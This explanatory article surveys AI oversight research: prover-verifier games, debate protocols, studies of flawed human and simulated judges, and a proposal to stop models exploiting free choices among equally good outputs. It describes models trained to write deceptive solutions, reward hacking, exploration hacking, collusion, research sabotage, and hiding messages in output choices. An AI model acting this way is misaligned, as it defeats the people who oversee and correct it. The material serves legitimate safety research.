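At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions on purpose, so that a weaker model could learn to reject them. The stronger model, called the *prover*, solved school maths problems with known answers. The weaker one, the *verifier*, scored the solutions. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's. Each round of training worked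 as follows:

1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Tell the prover at random to be either "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. In the helpful role, reward correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, reward incorrect solutions that it scores highly.
4. Add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

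The next verifier thus learns from examples that include the tricks that fooled the last one. To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate attackers against them and counted how many training steps each attacker needed to fool the verifier. The number rose from round to round. After the initial round, no sneaky attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size (measured by training computation). Attackers could still beat a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. The verifiers also got better at picking out a correct solution from an even mix of right and wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they tried only a few kinds of attack.

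The sneaky solutions changed too. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes or irrelevant remarks. A later one calculated the cost of painting some rooms tidily, except that it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error increased the amount of paint to buy from three gallons to four.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also reports a test of whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. Seventy-five paid reviewers had 45 seconds per solution and made about 16,000 judgements. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, but its accuracy improved only about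 half as much as with training for correctness alone.

The evidence on how well people judge sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten reviewers with a minute per solution judged the sneaky prover's work less accurately in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

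The method was also sensitive to its set-up. Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a similar model. In early rounds, a tiny classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by superficial features. A verifier that learns these features can identify which kind of prover wrote a solution without checking whether the solution is correct. By the last round, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. Under a different reward, however, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier didn't steadily improve.

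This kind of training needs known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which solutions should get the sneaky reward. It also teaches a model to write solutions that others can check, but these need not show how the model found the answer, so a copied answer with a sound derivation would pass. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* trains one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that they are easy to check. The split is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy, but the rewritten solution would be even weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

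### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Critique and debate both assume that the critic can locate the flaw. Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime. To support this, it divides the numbers up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and makes a subclaim for each, that the range contains no factor. In fact, the number is the product of two large primes, so exactly one subclaim is false.

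The critic can run the Fermat test and learn that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. If the rules require the critic to challenge one subclaim, it has to guess and will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. The AI making the claim may not know which subclaim is false either.

This is an *obfuscated argument*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as an argument with a flaw that would take too much computation for either debater to find. In the prime-number case, the critic could show the judge the Fermat test instead, but other false claims may have no such shortcut. Without one, the judge can't conclude anything from the critic's failure to find a flaw, because the critic would also find none in a long argument that was sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say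 that obfuscated arguments arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone setting out to produce them.

One earlier solution was to make the system write out its whole argument in a form the judge can check, instead of narrowing the dispute. An honest debater can then win without using much more computation than its opponent. But for a large program, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and debate was attractive mainly because it avoided that.

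### Making the claimant find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing but change who has to find a mistake. In *prover-estimator debate*, the prover defends a claim and the critic becomes an *estimator*, which only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
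4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question the judge can answer.

If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. In the prime-number case, it can give each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.9 percent, which fits its estimate that exactly one is false. To win, the prover has to name a subclaim for which 99.9 percent is clearly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either.

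The main theorem has two parts. *Soundness* means that an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover on average with only about as much computation, even if the argument is obfuscated. This is possible because the estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that this particular prover can't tell them from the true ones. The proof builds such an estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first.

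*Completeness* means that an honest prover can always win if it can break its claim into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way. Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect whether the conclusion is true.

A simplified calculation shows why stability matters. Suppose a prover makes 100 subclaims, all true, and its conclusion follows only if every one is true. The estimator can reject the conclusion by claiming that one subclaim is false, though it doesn't know which. It then assigns each subclaim a 99 percent probability, and the prover can show only that any given probability is one percentage point too low.

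Now suppose the conclusion follows if any 60 of the 100 subclaims are true. If the estimator rates the conclusion as less likely than not, its probabilities for the subclaims must average less than 80 percent. (Even if all 100 were true half the time and 59 were true the other half, the average would be 79.5 percent.) At least one probability is therefore more than 20 points too low, and the prover can point to it.

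For a program, the prover would need something like a broad set of tests. The estimator may give little weight to any single test, but together the tests make it likely that the program works. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. How useful it would be depends on how many important claims have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't address. The theorem needed a correction because an earlier preprint defined stability wrongly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.

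The guarantee also assumes that training produces systems that play the game well. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a company might use debate to argue that an AI that does research is safe. One obstacle they identify is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. They have ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method, and they don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. The sketch also assumes that human judges usually reward correct answers to the questions that debates end with.

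### What a critic can do for a flawed judge

A critic can help a judge who overlooks things, but may not help one who misjudges what the critic points out. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* separates these two failings in an experiment based on a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A player gives a one-word clue to a set of good words while avoiding a set of bad ones. A simple program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed before that.

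The researchers trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to give clues. Its reward came from simulated judges with known flaws. A *negligent* judge ignored two of the four bad words. A *biased* judge looked at all four but underrated how similar two of them were to the clue. In the version with a critic, the model also listed the good words it was aiming at. The critic, another model, earned its reward by naming a bad word that the guesser would choose before one of those good words.

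They also paid the model to hack. In some runs, it received an extra reward whenever the flawed judge scored a clue higher than a flawless judge would have. If a method still works when the model has a direct incentive to fool the judge, its success is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In the table, each arrow runs from the result without this extra reward to the result with it:

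| Judge | Help | True score | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | None | 3.29 → 3.29 | 100% → 100% |
| Negligent | None | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Negligent | Critic | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Biased | None | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Biased | Critic | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

With the extra reward and no critic, the negligent judge gave clues an average score of 4.00 when they were worth 1.73. The critic almost removed this problem by pointing out the bad words the judge would have ignored. It couldn't correct the biased judge, which still rated the words harmless after checking them. The true score fell less with the critic than without any help, but it fell about as far as with the critic (to 2.38) when the model listed its target words and there was no critic, so the list seems to have limited the damage rather than the critic.

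The researchers wrote both flaws into the judges' code, so the critic's success against negligence partly follows from the design. Real people can be negligent and biased at once. Several judges might correct one another's biases, but only if those biases differ.

### People who already know the AI's answer

Someone who evaluates a capable AI often knows or can guess its answer before hearing any criticism of it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how this affects people's judgement. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The AI answered 75 percent of them correctly.

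In the smaller task, which had more participants, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 and then revised their answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. Accuracy before the conversation was 55 percent across both groups. It rose to 69 percent for people who only talked to the model and 73 percent for those who also read both arguments. Both groups would have done better, at 75 percent, by always accepting the model's answer.

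The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved. But reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. On average, the odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled, compared with a fivefold rise in the other group. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, which is the kind of case that matters most for detecting a disguised hack. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, however.

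In the longer study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of things to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the items on the list were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

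Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the later part of the study, when they could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. If so, a reviewer would become more confident in an argument with many true steps and one false one, since most of what they check will be right.

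A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 percent, and two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores in the main study, but it gave no obvious advantage.

These studies are stronger evidence about confirmation bias than about debate. A list of things to check isn't an opponent with a reason to find the flaw, and reading two arguments isn't a full exchange. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the researchers write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". (*Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods that help a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI.)

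Experiments on debate itself have been more encouraging. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved the accuracy of both human and AI judges, with some exceptions when debates had few rounds or the debaters knew little that the judge didn't. Many of these experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. A debater could settle a dispute by quoting the story, which isn't possible when the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

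How well debate performs also depends on what it is compared with. Several studies compared it with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made trusting the adviser a poor strategy. A real AI is usually right, so trusting it is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment with weak AI judges in which debate had no consistent advantage over an adviser that chose its own side, although judges did better with debate when the AI was wrong. In 2025, they knew of no published test with a modern frontier model in which any such method had helped human judges do better than they did with an adviser that chose its own side.

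A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies record whether the judge rejected a flawed solution but not whether the judge found the flaw. Their collection of expert-checked solutions includes arguments with the right verdict on whether a program works but the wrong explanation of its flaw. A critic rewarded for such arguments in training learns to persuade, and may then persuade judges to reject correct work.

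### Allowing for errors in unknown places

If judges make systematic mistakes, a debate that ends with a judge's answer can still reward a false claim. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a remedy in 2025 for cases in which the judge is wrong on only a small share of questions but nobody knows which ones. Let μ be a distribution over questions, which says how often each question comes up. The assumption is

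Pr(the judge is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

The protocol then lets the critic overwrite some of the judge's answers. The critic chooses a rule R that marks certain questions. Whenever the judge answers a marked question during the debate, the critic may replace that answer with any other. The only limit is that R can mark at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

If a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, the critic can mark the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. It is allowed to correct all of them because they make up at most a fraction ε of the questions. But the critic can also replace right answers with wrong ones. With unlimited computing power on both sides, a prover can therefore win only if its argument would still hold after *any* change to a fraction ε of the answers.

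For example, suppose μ gives equal weight to 1,000 questions and ε is 0.2 percent, so the critic can overwrite two answers. A claim that depends on a single answer loses, even if it is true, but a claim survives if any three of five separate answers are enough to support it. If the debaters have limited computing power, the critic can mark only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. Irving was less sure what the protocol would guarantee in that case.

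The critic can't write out a decision for every possible question, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of the critic instead:

1. Give the critic the claim under debate and save a copy of its current state.
2. To find out whether a question is marked, ask the copy, then reset it so that it remembers nothing.
3. Put random questions from μ to the copy to check that it doesn't mark too many.
4. Run the debate, letting the critic overwrite the judge's answer to any question the copy marks.

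The copy's state is frozen before the debate starts, so the critic can't wait to see which answers go against it and then mark those. But the copy may have to work out a great deal in advance. Building the copy up gradually during the debate might help, but the same questions can come up in different branches of the argument, so the allowance can't simply be divided among the branches.

#### Which questions count towards ε?

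The guarantee depends heavily on the distribution μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily have to answer, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. These two distributions can be very different.

Suppose the judge always gets the leap-year rule for 1900 wrong but never makes any other mistake. If one ordinary question in 10,000 depends on that rule, the judge's error rate on ordinary questions is 0.01 percent. But if a dishonest prover learns to steer every debate towards the rule, the judge is wrong every time. A low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't protect against structured errors like this one once the debaters choose the questions.

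Researchers can measure the debaters' distribution by recording the questions that trained debaters ask, while they may not know the natural distribution. But if they use the debaters' distribution for μ, they have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of those questions, including strange ones that a debater may have picked because people get them wrong.

#### Two objections

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could establish ε by experiment. Many important questions have no correct answers available to compare with the judge's. Irving suggested two approaches. In one, which requires knowing μ, researchers can sometimes pay for better answers, for instance from a larger team with more expertise and time, and see how often the usual judge disagrees with them. This would underestimate ε if the expert team shared the judge's blind spots.

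The other approach is to raise ε until the AI stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this wasn't ideal. Researchers would learn how much error the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but not whether the judge's actual error rate is below that level.

Dai also worried that the critic could use its whole allowance on the claim being debated. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, the judge can answer every such question correctly, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so the critic can overwrite the answers to all of them. The prover would then lose even when it was right, unless it could prove its claim without the judge.

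The objection assumes that the critic chooses what to mark after seeing the claim, as it does in the version with the frozen copy. In the example with 1,000 questions, the critic would win whenever only two were relevant. Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions would give each relevant question more weight and make it harder for the critic to win this way, but the judge's error rate is also hardest to bound on those questions.

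## What if every answer is correct but the choice among them is exploited?

A critic in a debate can't expose an error if every answer is correct. For example, the coding model's day-counting functions are all correct, but they consistently load a package with a security weakness. Every test passes, and the harm comes from a pattern in the model's choices.

In *Unexploitable search* (May 2025), Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) call this the *exploitable search problem*. Many outputs earn the same reward, and a misaligned model picks among them to serve a goal that spans many queries. Pfau and Irving assume that no single answer can cause a catastrophe, so the danger comes from the combined effect of many answers. They propose making the model choose at random among these outputs, which would limit the harm without anyone having to detect it.

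### How much a free choice can carry

If eight solutions are equally good, the choice among them can carry three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. Over 1,000 queries, that makes 3,000 bits, or 375 characters of text at eight bits each. A model could use these to send a password and some instructions to anyone who knew how it numbered the solutions.

If the model picks uniformly at random, whatever message it might want to send, its choices carry nothing. Choices that are only roughly random still leak. In the table below, the model favours the solution that encodes its message and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven:

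| How often the model picks the encoding solution | Most it can send per query | Over 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Half the time | 0.60 bits | 596 bits |
| A quarter of the time | 0.083 bits | 83 bits |
| An eighth of the time (uniform) | 0 | 0 |

The choices are random only if the model assigns each solution the same probability, given everything it knows, including any secret, and the solution is then drawn by chance. A team can't confirm this by counting how often each solution appears, because a well-encrypted message looks random too.

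Random choice helps much more against attacks that need several bad answers together than against bad answers that each do damage alone. If one of the eight solutions loads the weak package, about 125 of 1,000 programs will still load it. But if an attack works only when 20 particular programs all load it, independent random choices will produce that combination about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

### The visible reward and the hidden one

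The training objective is the visible reward, which Pfau and Irving write as R(x, y), a number from 0 to 1 for answering query x with output y. Agent A's average reward over the queries it receives is E[R(x, A(x))]. Nobody can efficiently find the best possible output for every query, so Pfau and Irving compare A with A\*, an agent whose average reward is about as high as an efficient agent can get.

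A misaligned agent has to stay within some small margin ε of that average, or training will change it. Inside the margin it can pursue one of two things:

- It can maximise a hidden reward S(x, y), such as the number of programs that load the weak package.
- It can encode extra bits z, which have nothing to do with the query, in its choice of y.

An agent that cannot steer its choices enough to send a message will also struggle to steer them towards S, so preventing the messages would roughly prevent that steering too. Pfau and Irving mostly analyse the hidden reward.

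Their main example is research sabotage, in which an AI gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked. One commenter objected that such advice isn't as good as it could be. If people would recognise these problems once someone pointed them out, they would prefer advice that mentioned them, and training could reward that advice. That makes the example a case of deliberate underperformance, which debate might handle.

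The reply was that two kinds of case remain. In the first, a model may easily find a harmful solution, but nobody can find an argument people would understand that shows the harm. In the second, each answer may look harmless while a plan builds up over many answers, and no critic sees enough of them at once to notice it. The weak package fits the second case if the harm depends on how many programs use it.

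### Training for randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model's choices less random. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small experiments with a pass-or-fail reward, run from eight random starting models. In every case, the share of valid outputs approached 100 percent while their *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability, fell towards zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which a model can meet by repeating one good answer. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. If one passing solution appears 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, their rewards become 1.25 and 5, so the rarer one becomes more common.

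*Maximum-entropy* training directly rewards randomness, measured by the entropy −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of output y. Entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a related family of methods, train a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is pass-or-fail, a perfectly trained model would pick evenly among all the outputs that pass, so it would have no free choice left to exploit.

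The first obstacle is that Pfau and Irving expect the perfect solution to be intractable in most cases, so a safety argument about a real model can't rely on its properties. Training methods have improved since they wrote. *FlowRL* (2025) applied the GFlowNet idea to reasoning language models to keep their solutions varied. Earlier versions trained an extra network to estimate a normalising total for each prompt, which could make training unstable. *GFlowRL* (2026), from Microsoft Research, drops that network and reports stable training of large models. Stable training still falls far short of a perfectly even choice among all correct programs.

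The second obstacle is that a model short of the optimum can put its randomness into choices that don't matter. Suppose a function has ten variables with eight suitable names each, and there are eight packages it could load. Each choice adds up to three bits, so the maximum entropy is 33 bits. A model that picks every name at random but always loads the weak package has 30 bits, or 91 percent of the maximum. A model that picks the package and nine of the names at random has the same entropy score, although only the first model is exploiting its choice of package.

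### Requiring a random hash

Theoretical computer scientists have another way to take away the model's choice among solutions. A *hash function* turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The team picks a k-bit hash function at random and accepts a solution only if its hash is all zeros. Each solution has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of qualifying, so with eight solutions and k = 3, one qualifies on average, leaving the model little or no choice. The team can find the right k by raising it until the reward starts to fall.

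This takes a lot of computation, because there is no known shortcut for finding a qualifying solution. The model has to try about 2ᵏ solutions, which is about 1,000 for k = 10 and a million for k = 20. Pfau and Irving think k might have to be in the thousands, because a model could hide weaknesses across hundreds of lines of code by varying spacing, comments and names. Even k = 1,000 would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts, which is infeasible.

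A small k is practical but gives little protection. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that a model can keep rewording a solution until its hash meets the condition. With k = 10, it would need about 1,000 versions of its comments to keep the weak package. Another problem on the list is how to stop a model from deliberately doing badly while the team is setting k. That would make the reward fall early, so the team would settle on too low a value.

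### A game that punishes predictability

Pfau and Irving propose a game instead, based on a suggestion by David "Davidad" Dalrymple. Alice is the model in training, and Bob is her opponent. For each query, they play as follows:

1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil" and clears the others.
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the rule, submits an output.
3. If the rule clears her output, Alice wins.
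4. If the rule flags it, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the rule clears. Otherwise Alice wins.

The last step stops Bob from flagging everything, because he would then have no replacement to offer. "Evil" is only a label here, since Bob doesn't know Alice's hidden goal and his rule may have nothing to do with harm.

Suppose N outputs earn full marks and Alice has to submit one of them. Bob needs only one replacement, and every further output he clears gives Alice another way to win. He therefore does best by clearing one output and flagging the rest, so Alice wins only if she submits the one he cleared.

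Let pᵢ be the probability that Alice submits output i. Bob can clear whichever output she is least likely to submit, so her chance of winning is

min pᵢ ≤ 1/N

The two sides are equal only if every pᵢ is 1/N. Any unevenness makes Alice win less often, so she does best by choosing uniformly. Bob has to choose uniformly too, since Alice could otherwise submit the output he clears most often and win more than 1 time in N. These two strategies form the game's only *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own.

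With eight solutions, a model that always loads the weak package loses every round once Bob has learned this. A model that chooses evenly among them wins one round in eight, which is the best it can guarantee.

### Why at least half the outputs should be good

To get a safety guarantee from this, Pfau and Irving add the *symmetric solutions assumption*, that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without lowering the score much. If each bad output has its own good counterpart, at most half of the outputs are bad, and an output chosen uniformly at random is good at least half the time.

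The words "its own" matter because many bad programs can be near the same good one. Suppose a program has ten places where a model could insert a flaw that the checker misses. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, all within a few edits of the only clean one. A uniform choice among them would produce the clean version about once in 1,024 attempts. Each particular flaw would still appear only half the time, which gives some protection against a plan that needs the same flaw everywhere. Pfau and Irving acknowledge that they haven't yet defined "near", and the guarantee depends on that definition.

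### Giving Bob fewer rules

With unlimited computing power, the game has the same result as maximum-entropy training, a uniform choice among all good outputs. Pfau and Irving hope it will work better with limited computing power because the team can restrict Bob's rules.

One proposal is for Bob to write a short prompt. A separate language model measures how probable Alice's output is with and without the prompt, and the rule flags the output if it is less probable with the prompt. For example, if the prompt is "uses only the standard library", the rule would probably flag a function that loads an outside package. Training is simpler this way because Bob and Alice don't have to hold a conversation.

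Short prompts can describe which package a function loads, but not an arbitrary scheme for renaming its variables. Alice therefore gains nothing by randomising the names and has to vary the things that prompts can describe. If prompts could capture everything relevant to safety while their length grew only logarithmically with the solution's length, training could take exponentially less time than with an entropy reward on every token.

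In exchange for this saving, the restricted game covers only hidden goals that someone could describe briefly. A model could still hide a message in its variable names, since no short prompt describes the encoding. In the earlier example, the ten names can carry 30 bits per function.

The game also needs an Alice who can randomise and a Bob who tries to win. When there are only two good outputs, the game is matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's coin. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested language models on a version with unequal prizes and found that they played almost the same move every time. With an outside randomising tool, they could follow prescribed probabilities closely, but they didn't always choose the right probabilities themselves. Training on the game might fix this. But if Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they could collude through exploration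 hacking, never trying the moves that would expose each other.

### Could the game make an honest model worse?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on controlling misaligned AI systems, argued in the discussion of *Unexploitable search* that the proposal was heading in the wrong direction. If Bob has rules that flag insecure programs, he probably also has opposite rules that flag secure ones. If Alice never writes insecure code, Bob can win every time by playing an opposite rule and producing an insecure program with the same score. Alice can improve her chances only by writing insecure code some of the time. Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the bad behaviour from half the time to almost never.

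One of the post's authors replied that few of Bob's possible rules concern safety. Against an honest Alice, he would mostly play rules about structure, such as whether the function uses a loop, and these would only make her vary her style. The author also expected a uniformly random choice to be good almost always, because outputs that serve several harmful goals at once tend to look bad and lose visible reward. Greenblatt answered that this argument relied on the ideal randomness that the restricted rules were meant to replace.

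Greenblatt's objection seems right about the game as written. Bob can beat an Alice who never writes insecure programs by using a rule that clears only insecure ones, and no part of the game requires him to avoid this. How much this matters depends on how common the bad solutions are. If one package in eight is weak, an honest model that never loaded it would, after learning to play perfectly, load it an eighth of the time.

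The author then separated three possible aims. The least demanding is that Alice's answers cover nearly all the reasonable options, so that she can't consistently steer researchers away from one. The next is that she can't make many answers serve the same hidden goal. The most demanding is that she rarely serves any hidden goal, and the author doubted that the game could achieve this for weaknesses in code. This reply does not make each answer safe, which is reasonable when harm requires coordination, as in the attack on 20 programs, but not when one weak program is enough to cause harm.

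### Staying close to what a person would write

Greenblatt prefers to penalise a model for departing from how a capable person would do the work. The penalty is the KL divergence, the same measure that developers already use to keep a model near its starting point, but here the comparison is with people. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what such a penalty does at the optimum:

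π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the reference probability of output y, π\*(y) is its probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is the same for both, so training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

Suppose people load the weak package in one of every 1,000 functions, and all the correct functions earn the same reward. A perfectly trained model would also load it 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent if it chose uniformly among eight options. The protection weakens if loading the weak package earns more visible reward. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 in reward multiplies the odds of loading it by e², or about seven. The protection also doesn't prevent mistakes that people commonly make.

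A reliable human reference is hard to collect. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, considers a model that imitates people faithfully in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. If it learns only from complete human answers, it may later detect from small mistakes that an AI wrote the text so far, conclude that it is no longer in training, and give harmful continuations a high probability. A penalty based on that imitator would then pull the main model towards harm.

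The proposed solution is to have people continue text that an AI began:

1. Train the imitator on some complete human answers.
2. Let it write an answer to a new task, and cut the answer into chunks.
3. At each cut, ask a person to write the next chunk as well and as safely as they can.
4. Train the imitator on those chunks and repeat.

An AI-written opening then no longer shows that training is over. The write-up suggests chunks of about 200 words for ordinary imitation. An imitator used as a reference for a model trained by reinforcement learning would see text that is more obviously not human, so the chunks might have to be much shorter, which could make the human work more expensive.

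The author from UK AISI objected that this method needs a steady supply of capable people and ties the model to human ability. The institute wants to use AI for research at or beyond that level and doesn't want to assume such people will be available. The write-up acknowledges that a model can't discover new ways of reasoning through imitation, and that developers may need reinforcement learning to get near human performance on some tasks. Using an existing language model as the reference would be cheaper, but Greenblatt worries that it could be misaligned or much less capable than people.

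Where capable people can still do the work, Greenblatt's method looks better than the game, because the method favours ordinary choices over rare harmful ones, whereas the game treats them alike.

The UK AISI author was less sure. Even if access to such people were cheap, the author would want to know how many human examples the method needs and how long it takes to train away a model's initial harmful behaviour.

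### What has been tested

No one appears to have published a test of the game or a later theorem about it. The nearest evidence concerns the problem itself. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could write research proposals that a weaker AI scored near the top but a better-informed one judged poor.

UK AISI listed the experiment as open work in May 2025. Researchers would give a model a task and a hidden harmful objective, then compare GFlowNets, maximum-entropy training, KL penalties and games like this one. The author who replied to Greenblatt also proposed a test in which researchers first train a model to imitate code with security weaknesses, then train it on the game. The result would be convincing if the weaknesses fell back to their normal rate in a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples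 imitated.

Nobody has proved that the game still works when both players have limited computing power and limited data. UK AISI also asks for a proof that a given system does not use its free parameters but instead picks arbitrarily among equally good options.
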